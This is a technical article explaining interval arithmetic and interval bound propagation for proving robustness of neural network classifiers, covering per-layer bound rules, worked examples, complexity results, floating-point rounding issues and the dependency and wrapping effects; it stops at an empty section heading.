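# Interval arithmetic and interval bound propagation through neural networks

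## The verification problem and the idea of an interval bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving facts about the outputs of a neural network. It takes a whole region of inputs, such as every image that differs slightly from a given photograph, and works layer by layer to the output. For each neuron, it computes a lower and an upper bound that are guaranteed to hold for every input in the region. IBP belongs to neural network verification, a field that seeks mathematical guarantees about networks, whereas ordinary testing only checks sample inputs. The American mathematician Ramon Moore set out the underlying arithmetic before this field existed, in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, as a way to bound the errors in computer calculations.

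On most networks, the lower and upper bounds end up so far apart that they prove little. Researchers still use the method because it takes very little compute and because networks can be trained to have tighter bounds. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers using the classifiers' own interval bounds and found that the bounds became tight.

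### Networks, margins and the robustness question

A feed-forward network alternates two kinds of operation. An affine map takes a vector a and returns Wa + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b the biases; fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. An activation function then acts on each number separately. Most work on verification uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. For an input x the computation runs

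z₁ = W₁x + b₁, a₁ = ReLU(z₁), z₂ = W₂a₁ + b₂, a₂ = ReLU(z₂),

and so on. No activation follows the last affine map. In a classifier its outputs are the logits, one score f_j(x) for each class j, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

Let x be an image whose correct class is y, and let the perturbation radius ε be the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Let B be the set of all images x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i. This set is called an ℓ∞ ball. It is also a box, meaning a set given by one interval per coordinate, which makes it convenient for interval arithmetic. The robustness question is whether the network assigns class y to every x′ in B.

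Logit margins turn this into a question about signs. For each wrong class j, let

m_j(x′) = f_y(x′) − f_j(x′).

The network is robust at x exactly when the minimum of m_j over B is positive for every j ≠ y. With ten classes, there are nine minimisation problems per image. Gowal and colleagues treat robustness as one of a wider family of properties, each requiring some linear function of the outputs to keep its sign throughout a region. The same methods apply to all of them.

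### What testing and attacks leave open

Brute-force testing cannot verify the network on all of B. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so B has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, roughly 10²³⁶, and the worst image may not be at any of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more targeted search. It starts at a random point of B and computes how the network's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, changes with each pixel. It then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and resets any pixel that has left its interval to the nearest endpoint. It repeats this process many times, from several random starting points, until it finds an image that the network misclassifies or reaches its computation limit.

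One misclassified image in B disproves robustness, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, because the loss can have many local peaks and the search may have climbed the wrong ones. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1. PGD took 200 steps from each of 10 starting points and found no image that the network misclassified. An exhaustive search then found one within the same limits, which the network classified as a "two".

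PGD evaluates the margin at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum. A verifier instead computes a lower bound, a number at or below the true minimum. Bounds are *sound* if they contain every value that the network can take, and a sound lower bound above zero proves robustness.

If a sound method gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin of "eight" over "two", the network classifies no image in B as a two. If the bound is −0.4 instead, the true minimum might be 0.3 or −0.1, so the result is inconclusive. IBP is sound but incomplete, whereas a *complete* verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

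### Why exact answers are expensive

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we fix which of these every ReLU does, the network is a single affine function on the corresponding part of B, and linear programming, a fast standard technique, can find the smallest margin there. But there may be too many parts to check, because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The largest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues compared on small colour images had about 230,000 hidden units.

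A general shortcut is unlikely, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit the result to two papers. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact solver for ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), by Sälzer and Lange, showed that a single layer is enough to make the problem hard. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), closed a gap in an earlier proof by giving a polynomial bound on the length of a counterexample. Without that bound, a counterexample with real-valued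 inputs might be too long to check quickly.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why exact verification is hard by building a network from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether each variable can be set to true or false so that all m clauses, such as "A or B or not C", hold. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, and each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them each add 1/3 to the output when their term in the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts whatever the clause has contributed beyond 1/3. A clause with at least one true term therefore contributes exactly 1/3, and a clause with none contributes 0. Fractional inputs cannot give a higher maximum, since rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The output can reach m/3 only if the formula has a solution, so an exact verifier that could quickly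 bound this network's output could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that both problems remain hard for networks with one input in [0, 1] and layers only four neurons wide. It also proves that approximating the minimum output is hard, since it is NP-hard to tell a network whose minimum output is 0 from one whose minimum exceeds a fixed positive constant. Any fast and sound bounding method, including IBP, must therefore be loose on some networks unless P = NP.

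These theorems concern the worst case, which remains hard even when small random noise is added to the weights. Soltanalian added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, and showed that under a standard complexity assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network. The theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that a commercial solver could handle moderately sized networks, but Kaulen and colleagues report that challenging properties often remain out of reach with reasonable computing resources. Complete verifiers use incomplete ones to compute bounds quickly, then split the problem wherever those bounds fail to decide it.

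### Arithmetic with intervals

Interval arithmetic computes with pairs of numbers as ordinary arithmetic computes with single ones. Two years after his book, Moore (1968), in *Practical aspects of interval computation*, derived the rules from elementary facts about inequalities:

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- Subtraction: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- Multiplication: [a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

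Subtraction pairs opposite ends of the intervals, because the smallest difference is the smallest first number minus the largest second one. For example, [1, 2] − [0, 3] = [1 − 3, 2 − 0] = [−2, 2]. Multiplication requires all four products of the ends, because negative numbers can reverse the order. For [−1, 2] · [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the answer is [−4, 8]. Multiplying by a fixed number, such as a trained weight, only requires scaling both ends and swapping them if the number is negative, so −2 · [1, 3] = [−6, −2].

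The *inclusion property* makes these rules sound. If x lies in the interval X and y lies in Y, then x + y lies in X + Y, and likewise for the other operations. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), which describes an interval library for the theorem prover PVS, states the property as a separate lemma for each operation. It also extends to formulas that chain many operations. Enlarging an operation's input intervals gives an output interval that contains the original one, so the same holds for the whole formula. A single number is an interval of width zero, on which the rules return the formula's exact value. Widening that interval to X gives a result that still contains this value, so the result for X contains the formula's value at every number in X. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase of the interval discrete Fourier transform* (2022) calls this the fundamental theorem of interval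 computations and credits the full proof to Moore.

Moore illustrated the benefit with a sequence of integrals that satisfies Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁ and starts at I₀ = 0.63212…. Rounding I₀ to 0.63 and computing exactly from there gives I₇ = 10.8, but the true value is about 0.112. The interval calculation starts from [0.63, 0.64] and gives [−39.6, 10.8], which contains the true value but is so wide that the answer is clearly worthless. The width grows by a factor of n at step n, from 0.01 to 0.01 × 7! = 50.4. Computing backwards from I₇ in [0.11, 0.12] to I₀ divides the width by the same factors, so the final interval is only about 0.000002 wide.

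In that example the interval is as narrow as it can be, because the recurrence spreads its starting values that far. Often the rules give an interval wider than the true range. Kearfott, in *Interval Computations*, evaluates x(x − 1) on [0, 1] and gets [−1, 0], which is sound but four times as wide as the true range, [−1/4, 0].

Because machine numbers have finitely many digits, a sound implementation must also round every lower end down and every upper end up. Rounding to the nearest number could narrow the interval enough to exclude the exact result.

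Interval arithmetic propagates the box B through each of the network's affine maps and activations in turn, giving an interval [l_j, u_j] for every logit j. If l_y − u_j is positive for every wrong class j, the correct class y has the highest logit throughout B, which completes the proof. Gowal and colleagues report that this takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

This procedure is an instance of abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s for proving properties of software. A program may have too many possible states to list, so the analysis uses a simpler description that covers all of them. An *abstract domain* is a family of such descriptions, together with a rule for each program operation that turns a description of the inputs into one that covers every possible output. A neural network is a short program of affine maps and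 activations, so the theory applies directly. The box domain keeps two numbers per neuron, which is enough to compare logits, but discards every relation between neurons. It is about the simplest domain that can prove robustness, since the signs of the neurons alone are not enough to determine which of two positive logits is larger. Richer domains, such as zonotopes, keep some relations between neurons but take more computation.

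### Accuracy measures and datasets

Researchers in this field summarise a classifier with two figures. *Standard accuracy* (also called clean or natural accuracy) is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated ε. Some papers instead report verified error, which is 100 percent minus certified accuracy. For example, Gowal and colleagues reached a verified error of 67.96 percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in 2018, which is a certified accuracy of 32.04 percent.

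Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, used a linear relaxation when time ran out, and counted any image still undecided as vulnerable. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of images that are robust. Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound, and undecided images fall in the gap between the two.

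Three image datasets appear repeatedly, nearly always with the same radii. Pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so on 8-bit images ε = 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 256 levels.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
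| Tiny ImageNet | everyday objects and animals, 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 1/255 |

MNIST tolerates much larger radii because its digits are nearly black and white, so a stroke is still easy to tell from its background after a change of 0.3. Published scores on these datasets tend to overstate how well the methods work. Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in certified training commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use for their reported scores. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on CIFAR-10 images outside the test set instead, every method they compared scored worse.

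## How a box passes through each layer

IBP carries a box through a network using a rule for each type of layer. Most of these rules are exact for a single layer, meaning that each output interval is as narrow as the input box allows. The looseness in IBP's final bounds comes from applying these rules one after another.

### Affine layers

An interval [l, u] has centre c = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. For a whole layer, c and r are vectors with one entry per neuron. Any point of the box then has the form x = c + d, where each dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output neuron i of an affine layer computes

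zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ = (Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + bᵢ) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ.

The part in brackets is the same at every point of the box. In the other sum, each dⱼ can vary independently, so the sum is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as its weight Wᵢⱼ. The maximum is Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, and the minimum is the negative of that. For the whole layer this gives

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where the matrix |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.

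Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [−1, 2]. Both input intervals have centre 0.5, and their radii are 0.5 and 1.5. The new centre is 2 · 0.5 − 3 · 0.5 + 1 = 0.5 and the new radius is 2 · 0.5 + 3 · 1.5 = 5.5, so the output interval is [−5, 6]. The input (0, 2) gives −5, and (1, −1) gives 6. For any affine neuron, each end of the output interval is reached at some corner of the input box, so no narrower interval would be sound.

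These bounds are exact for each coordinate separately. Different neurons usually reach their extremes at different corners of the input box, so the output box also contains combinations of values that no input produces. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1], then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can each equal 2, but not for the same input.

Some programs work with the ends of the intervals instead. Let W⁺ hold the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and let W⁻ hold the sizes of the negative weights, so that W = W⁺ − W⁻. Then

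new lower end = W⁺l − W⁻u + b, new upper end = W⁺u − W⁻l + b.

The result is the same interval. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, splits the weights by sign in this way to speed up large matrix products, as Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. A convolution is an affine map that reuses a small set of weights, so the same method applies. A program can run the ordinary convolution on the centres, then run it again on the radii with the absolute values of the weights and no bias.

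The rule for a single layer also has uses outside verification. *InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) trains one network on a series of tasks and tries to preserve its performance on earlier ones. It stores a box that covers most of a layer's past activations. When training changes the weights by ΔW and the biases by Δb, it applies the affine rule to ΔW and Δb over that box, which gives exact bounds on how far each of the layer's outputs has moved. The training loss penalises large movements. The method treats each affine layer of the classifier separately, because bounds carried through the entire network would be far too loose.

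### Activations, pooling and other layers

The remaining rules are easier to state with lower and upper ends.

| Operation | Output interval |
|---|---|
| Increasing activation f on [l, u] | [f(l), f(u)] |
| Activation f with a single minimum at m, where l ≤ m ≤ u | [f(m), max(f(l), f(u))] |
| Max pooling over intervals [lᵢ, uᵢ] | [max lᵢ, max uᵢ] |
| Batch normalisation at test time, with scale s and shift t | [sl + t, su + t], with the ends swapped if s is negative |
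| Residual addition of [a, b] and [c, d] | [a + c, b + d] |
| Product of [a, b] and [c, d] | smallest and largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |

ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are all increasing functions, so their smallest and largest values on an interval are at its ends. For example, ReLU turns [−1, 3] into [0, 3]. Applying the function to the centre of an interval doesn't generally give the centre of the output interval. ReLU maps 1, the centre of [−1, 3], to 1, but the centre of [0, 3] is 1.5. Gowal and colleagues therefore convert the intervals to lower and upper ends before each activation and back to centres and radii before each affine layer.

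For an activation that falls and then rises, evaluating only the endpoints of the input interval can give an unsound output interval. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth function similar to ReLU, has a minimum of about −0.278 near z = −1.278. On [−3, 1], its endpoint values are about −0.142 and 0.731. The interval between them misses the lower values near the minimum, so the correct output interval is [−0.278, 0.731], widened slightly to allow for rounding. If the input interval lies entirely to one side of the minimum, SiLU is monotone there and the endpoints are enough. Periodic functions such as sine need the same check for each peak and trough inside the interval.

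Max pooling replaces a small patch of neurons with their largest value. Raising an input never lowers the maximum, so the output interval runs from the largest lower bound to the largest upper bound. For example, four neurons with intervals [0, 3], [1, 2], [−1, 5] and [−2, 0] give [1, 5]. Average pooling is affine, so the rule for affine layers applies.

Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each activation, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation usually come from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. At test time both are constants stored with the network, so the layer is a fixed scaling and shift of each neuron. A program can multiply this scaling into the weights of the preceding affine layer. Doing so doesn't change the bounds, because scaling one coordinate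 maps a box exactly onto another box.

A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. IBP adds their intervals as if the two outputs could vary independently, although both depend on the same input. The resulting interval is sound but usually wider than necessary.

Products of two intervals arise in attention layers, which multiply activations together, and in affine layers whose weights are intervals. When one factor is fixed, the product is linear in the other, so its minimum and maximum are among the four products of endpoints. Squaring a neuron should use the rule for a function with a minimum, since both factors are the same number. The square of [−1, 2] is [0, 4], but the product rule gives [−2, 4].

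Dividing by [c, d] means multiplying by the inverse interval [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain zero. If it does, the quotient has no useful bound, and Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, return [−∞, ∞].

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1], that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

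Each input has centre 0 and radius 1. The first affine layer has weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no biases. Its outputs both have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they lie in [−2, 2]. Both intervals contain positive and negative numbers, so both ReLUs are unstable, meaning some inputs may switch them on and others off. ReLU changes each interval to [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. The last layer adds the two neurons, giving centre 2 and radius 2.

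IBP therefore proves that y lies in [0, 4], although the true range of y is [0, 2]. This bound is enough to prove that y never exceeds 5, but not that y never exceeds 3, which is also true.

### Merging the last layer with the margin

The simplest lower bound on the margin between the correct logit y and another logit j is l_y − u_j, the lower end of y's interval minus the upper end of j's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) defines the worst-case margin this way in its training loss. The subtraction uses these two extremes even if no single input produces both.

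Suppose the last hidden layer has one neuron h in [0, 2], and the logits are h + 1 for the correct class and h for the other. The correct class's logit is larger by exactly 1 for every input. But the logit intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2], so using them separately gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the difference, and the proof fails.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the last affine layer with the margin before computing any bounds. Let w_y and w_j be the rows of the last weight matrix for the correct class y and another class j. The margin is itself an affine function of the last hidden layer,

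m_j = (w_y − w_j) · h + (b_y − b_j),

so the affine rule gives its exact minimum over the box for h. In the example, the merged weight is 1 − 1 = 0 and the merged bias is 1. The interval for h no longer matters, and the bound is exactly 1.

Merging leaves the centre of the margin unchanged but can reduce its radius, which is (|w_y| + |w_j|) · r with separate boxes and |w_y − w_j| · r after merging. A hidden neuron whose two weights have opposite signs contributes equally to both radii. If the weights have the same sign, merging reduces the radius by twice the smaller absolute weight times that neuron's radius. In the example, both weights are 1 and the radius is 1, so the bound rises by 2, from −1 to 1. Merging never makes the bound worse, and it helps most when the two classes have similar weights on the same hidden neurons.

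The improvement depends on multiplying the matrices before propagating the box. Passing the logit box through a separate layer that subtracts logits gives the unmerged bound. The same multiplication can tighten bounds wherever one affine map directly follows another. The subtraction cannot be merged with layers before the last ReLU, because the combined function would no longer be affine.

### Counting the cost

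An ordinary pass through a fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs takes mn multiplications. The centre and radius rule takes 2mn, since it multiplies W by c and |W| by r. Working with lower and upper ends takes four matrix products: W⁺l, W⁻u, W⁺u and W⁻l. Converting between the two forms adds a few operations per neuron, which Gowal and colleagues consider worthwhile because affine layers usually account for most of the computation. Because of the two products per layer, IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes, regardless of ε.

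The box for the last hidden layer is computed once per image and reused for every wrong class. With ten classes, the nine merged margins differ only in the last small matrix product.

The memory for storing boxes grows linearly with the number of neurons, at two numbers per neuron. All the boxes for Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network take about 460,000 numbers, or 1.8 megabytes in single precision, compared with about 68 megabytes for the network's 17 million parameters. A program that only computes the final margins can discard each box after computing the next, but exact verifiers keep the boxes as intermediate bounds.

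Richer descriptions than a box need much more memory. A zonotope expresses each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. An MNIST input box written as a zonotope has 784 noise terms, one per pixel. A layer of 1,000 neurons then needs 784,000 weights for these terms, compared with 2,000 numbers for a box, and activation functions can add more noise terms.

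### Rounding in the verifier

The rules above assume exact arithmetic, but a computed interval counts as a proof only if it also covers the rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding caused two verifiers to return false proofs, and Tsao and Talbot showed the same for several more recent verifiers.

The usual remedy is outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, includes a rounding mode for each direction. The number 0.1, for example, has no exact binary form, so its tightest possible interval runs from the nearest machine number below it to the nearest one above. In each further operation, rounding widens the interval by at most one step at either end, and the result still contains the exact answer. ReLU causes no rounding,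 but software for the sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent does, and the interval must also cover that software's error.

Another approach is to compute normally and add a bound on the total error. In single precision, rounding to the nearest machine number changes a result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size, or about 0.00000006. Here u is the unit roundoff, not an upper bound on a neuron. A neuron with n inputs adds n products of a weight and an activation, and the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

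nu/(1 − nu) · Σⱼ |wⱼ||xⱼ|,

provided that nu is below 1 and nothing overflows. Products extremely close to zero need a further allowance, which is negligible in practice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the slightly tighter factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which also works when nu is 1 or more. Both versions hold for any order of summation.

The error depends on the sizes of the individual products, so it can be large compared with the answer if positive and negative products nearly cancel. For a neuron connected to all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 0.00018. If the absolute values of the products sum to 100, the computed value could be wrong by up to 0.018.

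The rounding error in Wc is at most γ|W||c|, where γ = nu/(1 − nu). A verifier can add this bound to the radius, which becomes |W|(r + γ|c|), plus a small allowance for adding the bias and for rounding in the radius itself. This still takes only two matrix products, which can run in an ordinary fast library.

For IBP the allowance is normally small. Pixel values are at most 1, so in the first layer the rounding error is at most 0.00018 · Σⱼ |wⱼ| for a neuron connected to every pixel value. With ε = 8/255, the perturbation gives a radius of about 0.031 · Σⱼ |wⱼ|, more than 150 times as large. A 3 × 3 convolution over three colour channels has only 27 terms per output, and its perturbation radius is about 20,000 times the rounding error. However, a margin bound barely above zero is not a proof unless it includes the allowance.

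### Rounding in the deployed network

If a verifier accounts for its own rounding errors, its interval is guaranteed to contain the network's output in exact arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, so its output may fall outside the interval. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it covers the exact output, and practically sound if it covers every output that the deployed network can give.

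Much of the difficulty comes from the order of addition. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can give slightly different answers. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in the batch. On some systems, the order also varies from run to run.

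Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic with outward rounding covers the deployed network's output if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the network. The guarantee no longer holds if the network may use any order. Interval arithmetic accounts only for the rounding in its own order of summation, and another order may round at different steps and give a result outside the interval. Simple fixes, such as always adding the numbers in decreasing order, do not solve the problem in general. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard.

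Szász and colleagues also ran networks in eight environments, using two software libraries, CPUs and GPUs, and different batch sizes. The results indicated that the order of summation differed between environments. They then tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, which uses IBP for its initial bounds, and the linear-relaxation methods DeepPoly and β-CROWN. None of the verifiers covered every output the test networks could give under a different precision or summation order. These networks were designed to be unusually sensitive to such changes, so the experiment shows that the verifiers' bounds are not guaranteed to hold in general, but it does not measure how often they fail for ordinary networks.

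Murray found more reassuring evidence on ordinary networks. He examined a certifier that bounds how quickly a network's margins can change and assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. He tested it on three conventionally trained image classifiers in single precision, searching around the certified test images at their standard radii. He found no image that contradicted a certificate, though the search could have missed some. Murray attributes this result to the small rounding errors of these particular models, and the certifier never checks that those errors are small.

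The error bound for dot products holds for any order of summation, so it can also cover the deployed network. Suppose a box contains all the activations the deployed network can produce at one layer. Their absolute values are at most |c| + r, so adding γ|W|(|c| + r) to the next radius covers the network's rounding, except when it adds the bias. Repeating this at every layer gives a box for the deployed output under standard floating-point rules.

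Even if the analysis merges the last layer, the deployed network computes each logit separately, so the rounding errors of two logits need not cancel. Murray's allowance therefore grows with |w_y| + |w_j| rather than the smaller |w_y − w_j|. For the logits h + 1 and h, with h at most 2, rounding in single precision changes h + 1 by at most 3 · 2⁻²⁴, so the computed margin is at least 0.9999998, compared with 1 in exact arithmetic.

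Few verifiers take any of these precautions. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. PyRAT has an outward-rounding mode whose bounds contain the exact output, but it works only on a CPU, and users can switch it off to save time. Tsao and Talbot explain that PyRAT's GPU version runs on PyTorch, a machine learning library that offers no control over the rounding direction. Their own solver, JET, performs outward-rounded interval arithmetic on a GPU.

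GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, replaces the coefficients in its linear bounds with intervals and rounds them outward. It also moves every term of a sum to the next machine number, in order to cover all orders of summation. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), this doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of floating-point operations, and rules out standard matrix libraries. Szász and colleagues dispute that any existing method is sound when the order of summation can vary, but they did not test GPUPoly.

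GPUPoly's certified accuracy can depend heavily on floating-point precision. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε ≈ 0.0025, Murray measured a certified accuracy of 41.26 percent in double precision, where accounting for rounding did not lower it, and 0.02 percent in single precision. GPUPoly traces each bound back through the network to the inputs, and the outward rounding accumulates along the way. On an MNIST network the drop was much smaller, from 97.09 to 90.46 percent.

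Murray's method subtracts a single rounding allowance from each margin. On the same CIFAR-10 network, its certified accuracy fell from 35.95 percent in exact arithmetic to 16.96 percent in single precision. Also running the network in double precision, to measure the actual rounding errors, raised it to 27.52 percent. These figures are for perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, a larger region than the box that GPUPoly had to certify. In half precision, neither method certified any images. Murray's guarantee assumes standard floating-point rules, and extending it to fused operations and reduced-precision accelerators remains future work.

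## The dependency problem and the wrapping effect

Even when the interval rule for each layer is exact, chaining the rules can give bounds for the whole network that are thousands of times too wide. Numerical analysts knew the two causes long before anyone applied intervals to neural networks. The *dependency problem* arises when a formula uses one variable several times and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as an independent variable. The *wrapping effect* arises when each step of a computation produces a set that isn't a box, encloses it in one, and passes the whole box to the next step. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) treats them as separate sources of inaccuracy. They usually occur together in a network, but small examples can show each by itself.

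### Repeated variables

The expression x − x is zero for every x. If x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], because the subtraction rule combines the smallest value of the first copy with the largest value of the second. The result is always twice as wide as the interval for x.

The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output neuron subtracts one from the other. The network always outputs 0, but for x in [0, 1] IBP gives [−1, 1].

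Repeating a variable does not loosen the bounds if every copy moves the result in the same direction. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x + x by [0, 2], which is exact. The bounds become loose when copies partly or fully cancel. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) gives the example of adding 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables in [−1, 1]. The sum simplifies to 2 + z, so its true range is [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two expressions separately, by [−2, 4] and [−3, 5], and adds these bounds to get [−5, 9], which is seven times as wide as the true range.

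Rewriting a formula can remove the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of Kearfott's x(x − 1) on [0, 1], but the equivalent formula (x − 1/2)² − 1/4 contains x only once and gives the exact range, [−1/4, 0]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of any formula that uses only continuous operations and contains each variable only once.

Networks are far from meeting that condition. If we write an output as a single formula in the inputs, each input appears once for every path from it to the output. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, every input appears 10,000 times.

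The worked example in the previous section had two inputs in [−1, 1] and computed

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

IBP bounded both hidden neurons by [0, 2] and the output by [0, 4]. Each hidden interval is exact, but the two neurons cannot both reach 2 at the same input. The first reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where the second is ReLU(0) = 0.

We can find the true maximum of y by checking each on-off pattern. If both neurons are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, y is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is again at most 2. If both are off, y is 0. The true range is therefore [0, 2]. IBP gets an upper bound of 4 because it sets x₂ to 1 in the first neuron and to −1 in the second.

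Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with a similar pair of neurons. Bounding each neuron by its own interval gives an upper bound of 7/2 on their sum. Writing the neurons' bounds as linear functions of the inputs lets x₂ cancel and lowers the upper bound to 5/2. Kern and colleagues add that chained computations amplify the dependency problem, since each stage starts from the loose bounds produced by the one before. This applies to deep networks because they chain many layers.

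A residual connection repeats a variable by adding an input to a function of that same input. Suppose a residual block computes x + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. The two terms cancel when x is negative, and the second is zero otherwise, so the block computes ReLU(x), whose range is [0, 1]. IBP bounds the two terms separately and adds [−1, 1] to [0, 1], which gives [−1, 2], an interval three times as wide as the true range.

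### Boxes around tilted sets

Wrapping occurs even when no layer repeats a variable. Consider a layer without an activation that computes

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Each formula contains each input once. The weight matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) divided by √2, is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. It maps the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] to a square of the same size whose corners lie on the axes, at distance √2 from the origin. The smallest axis-aligned box containing this tilted square has radius √2 in both coordinates and twice the square's area.

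IBP passes the box rather than the tilted square to the next layer. If that layer has the same weights, it computes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 = x₁ and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 = x₂, so it returns every point to where it started. The true set of outputs is the original square, with radius 1, but IBP multiplies the radius by √2 again and gets 2.

Each further layer multiplies the IBP radius by √2. After ten layers, the true radius is 1 and the IBP radius is (√2)¹⁰ = 32. After twenty, the IBP radius is 1,024.

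Substituting the first layer's formulas into the second gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₁ − x₂)/2 for the first output. The x₂ terms cancel algebraically, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and doesn't cancel them. In a network without activations, wrapping and dependency are therefore two descriptions of the same failure to cancel. Merging the layers would restore the cancellation, but the ReLUs between layers prevent this in an ordinary network.

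Moore studied the effect in differential equations, where a computer follows a set of starting points through many small time steps. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) returns to his classical example, in which every point moves around a circle at constant speed. A square of starting points rotates without changing size. If the computation puts a new box around the result after each rotation by an angle θ, the box's width grows by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ| each time. After eight rotations of 45 degrees, the true square is back in its starting position, but a box that began 0.1 wide has grown to 1.6 wide.

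Smaller steps widen the box more. A full turn in sixteen steps widens it by a factor of about 72, and the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink.

### Growth over many layers

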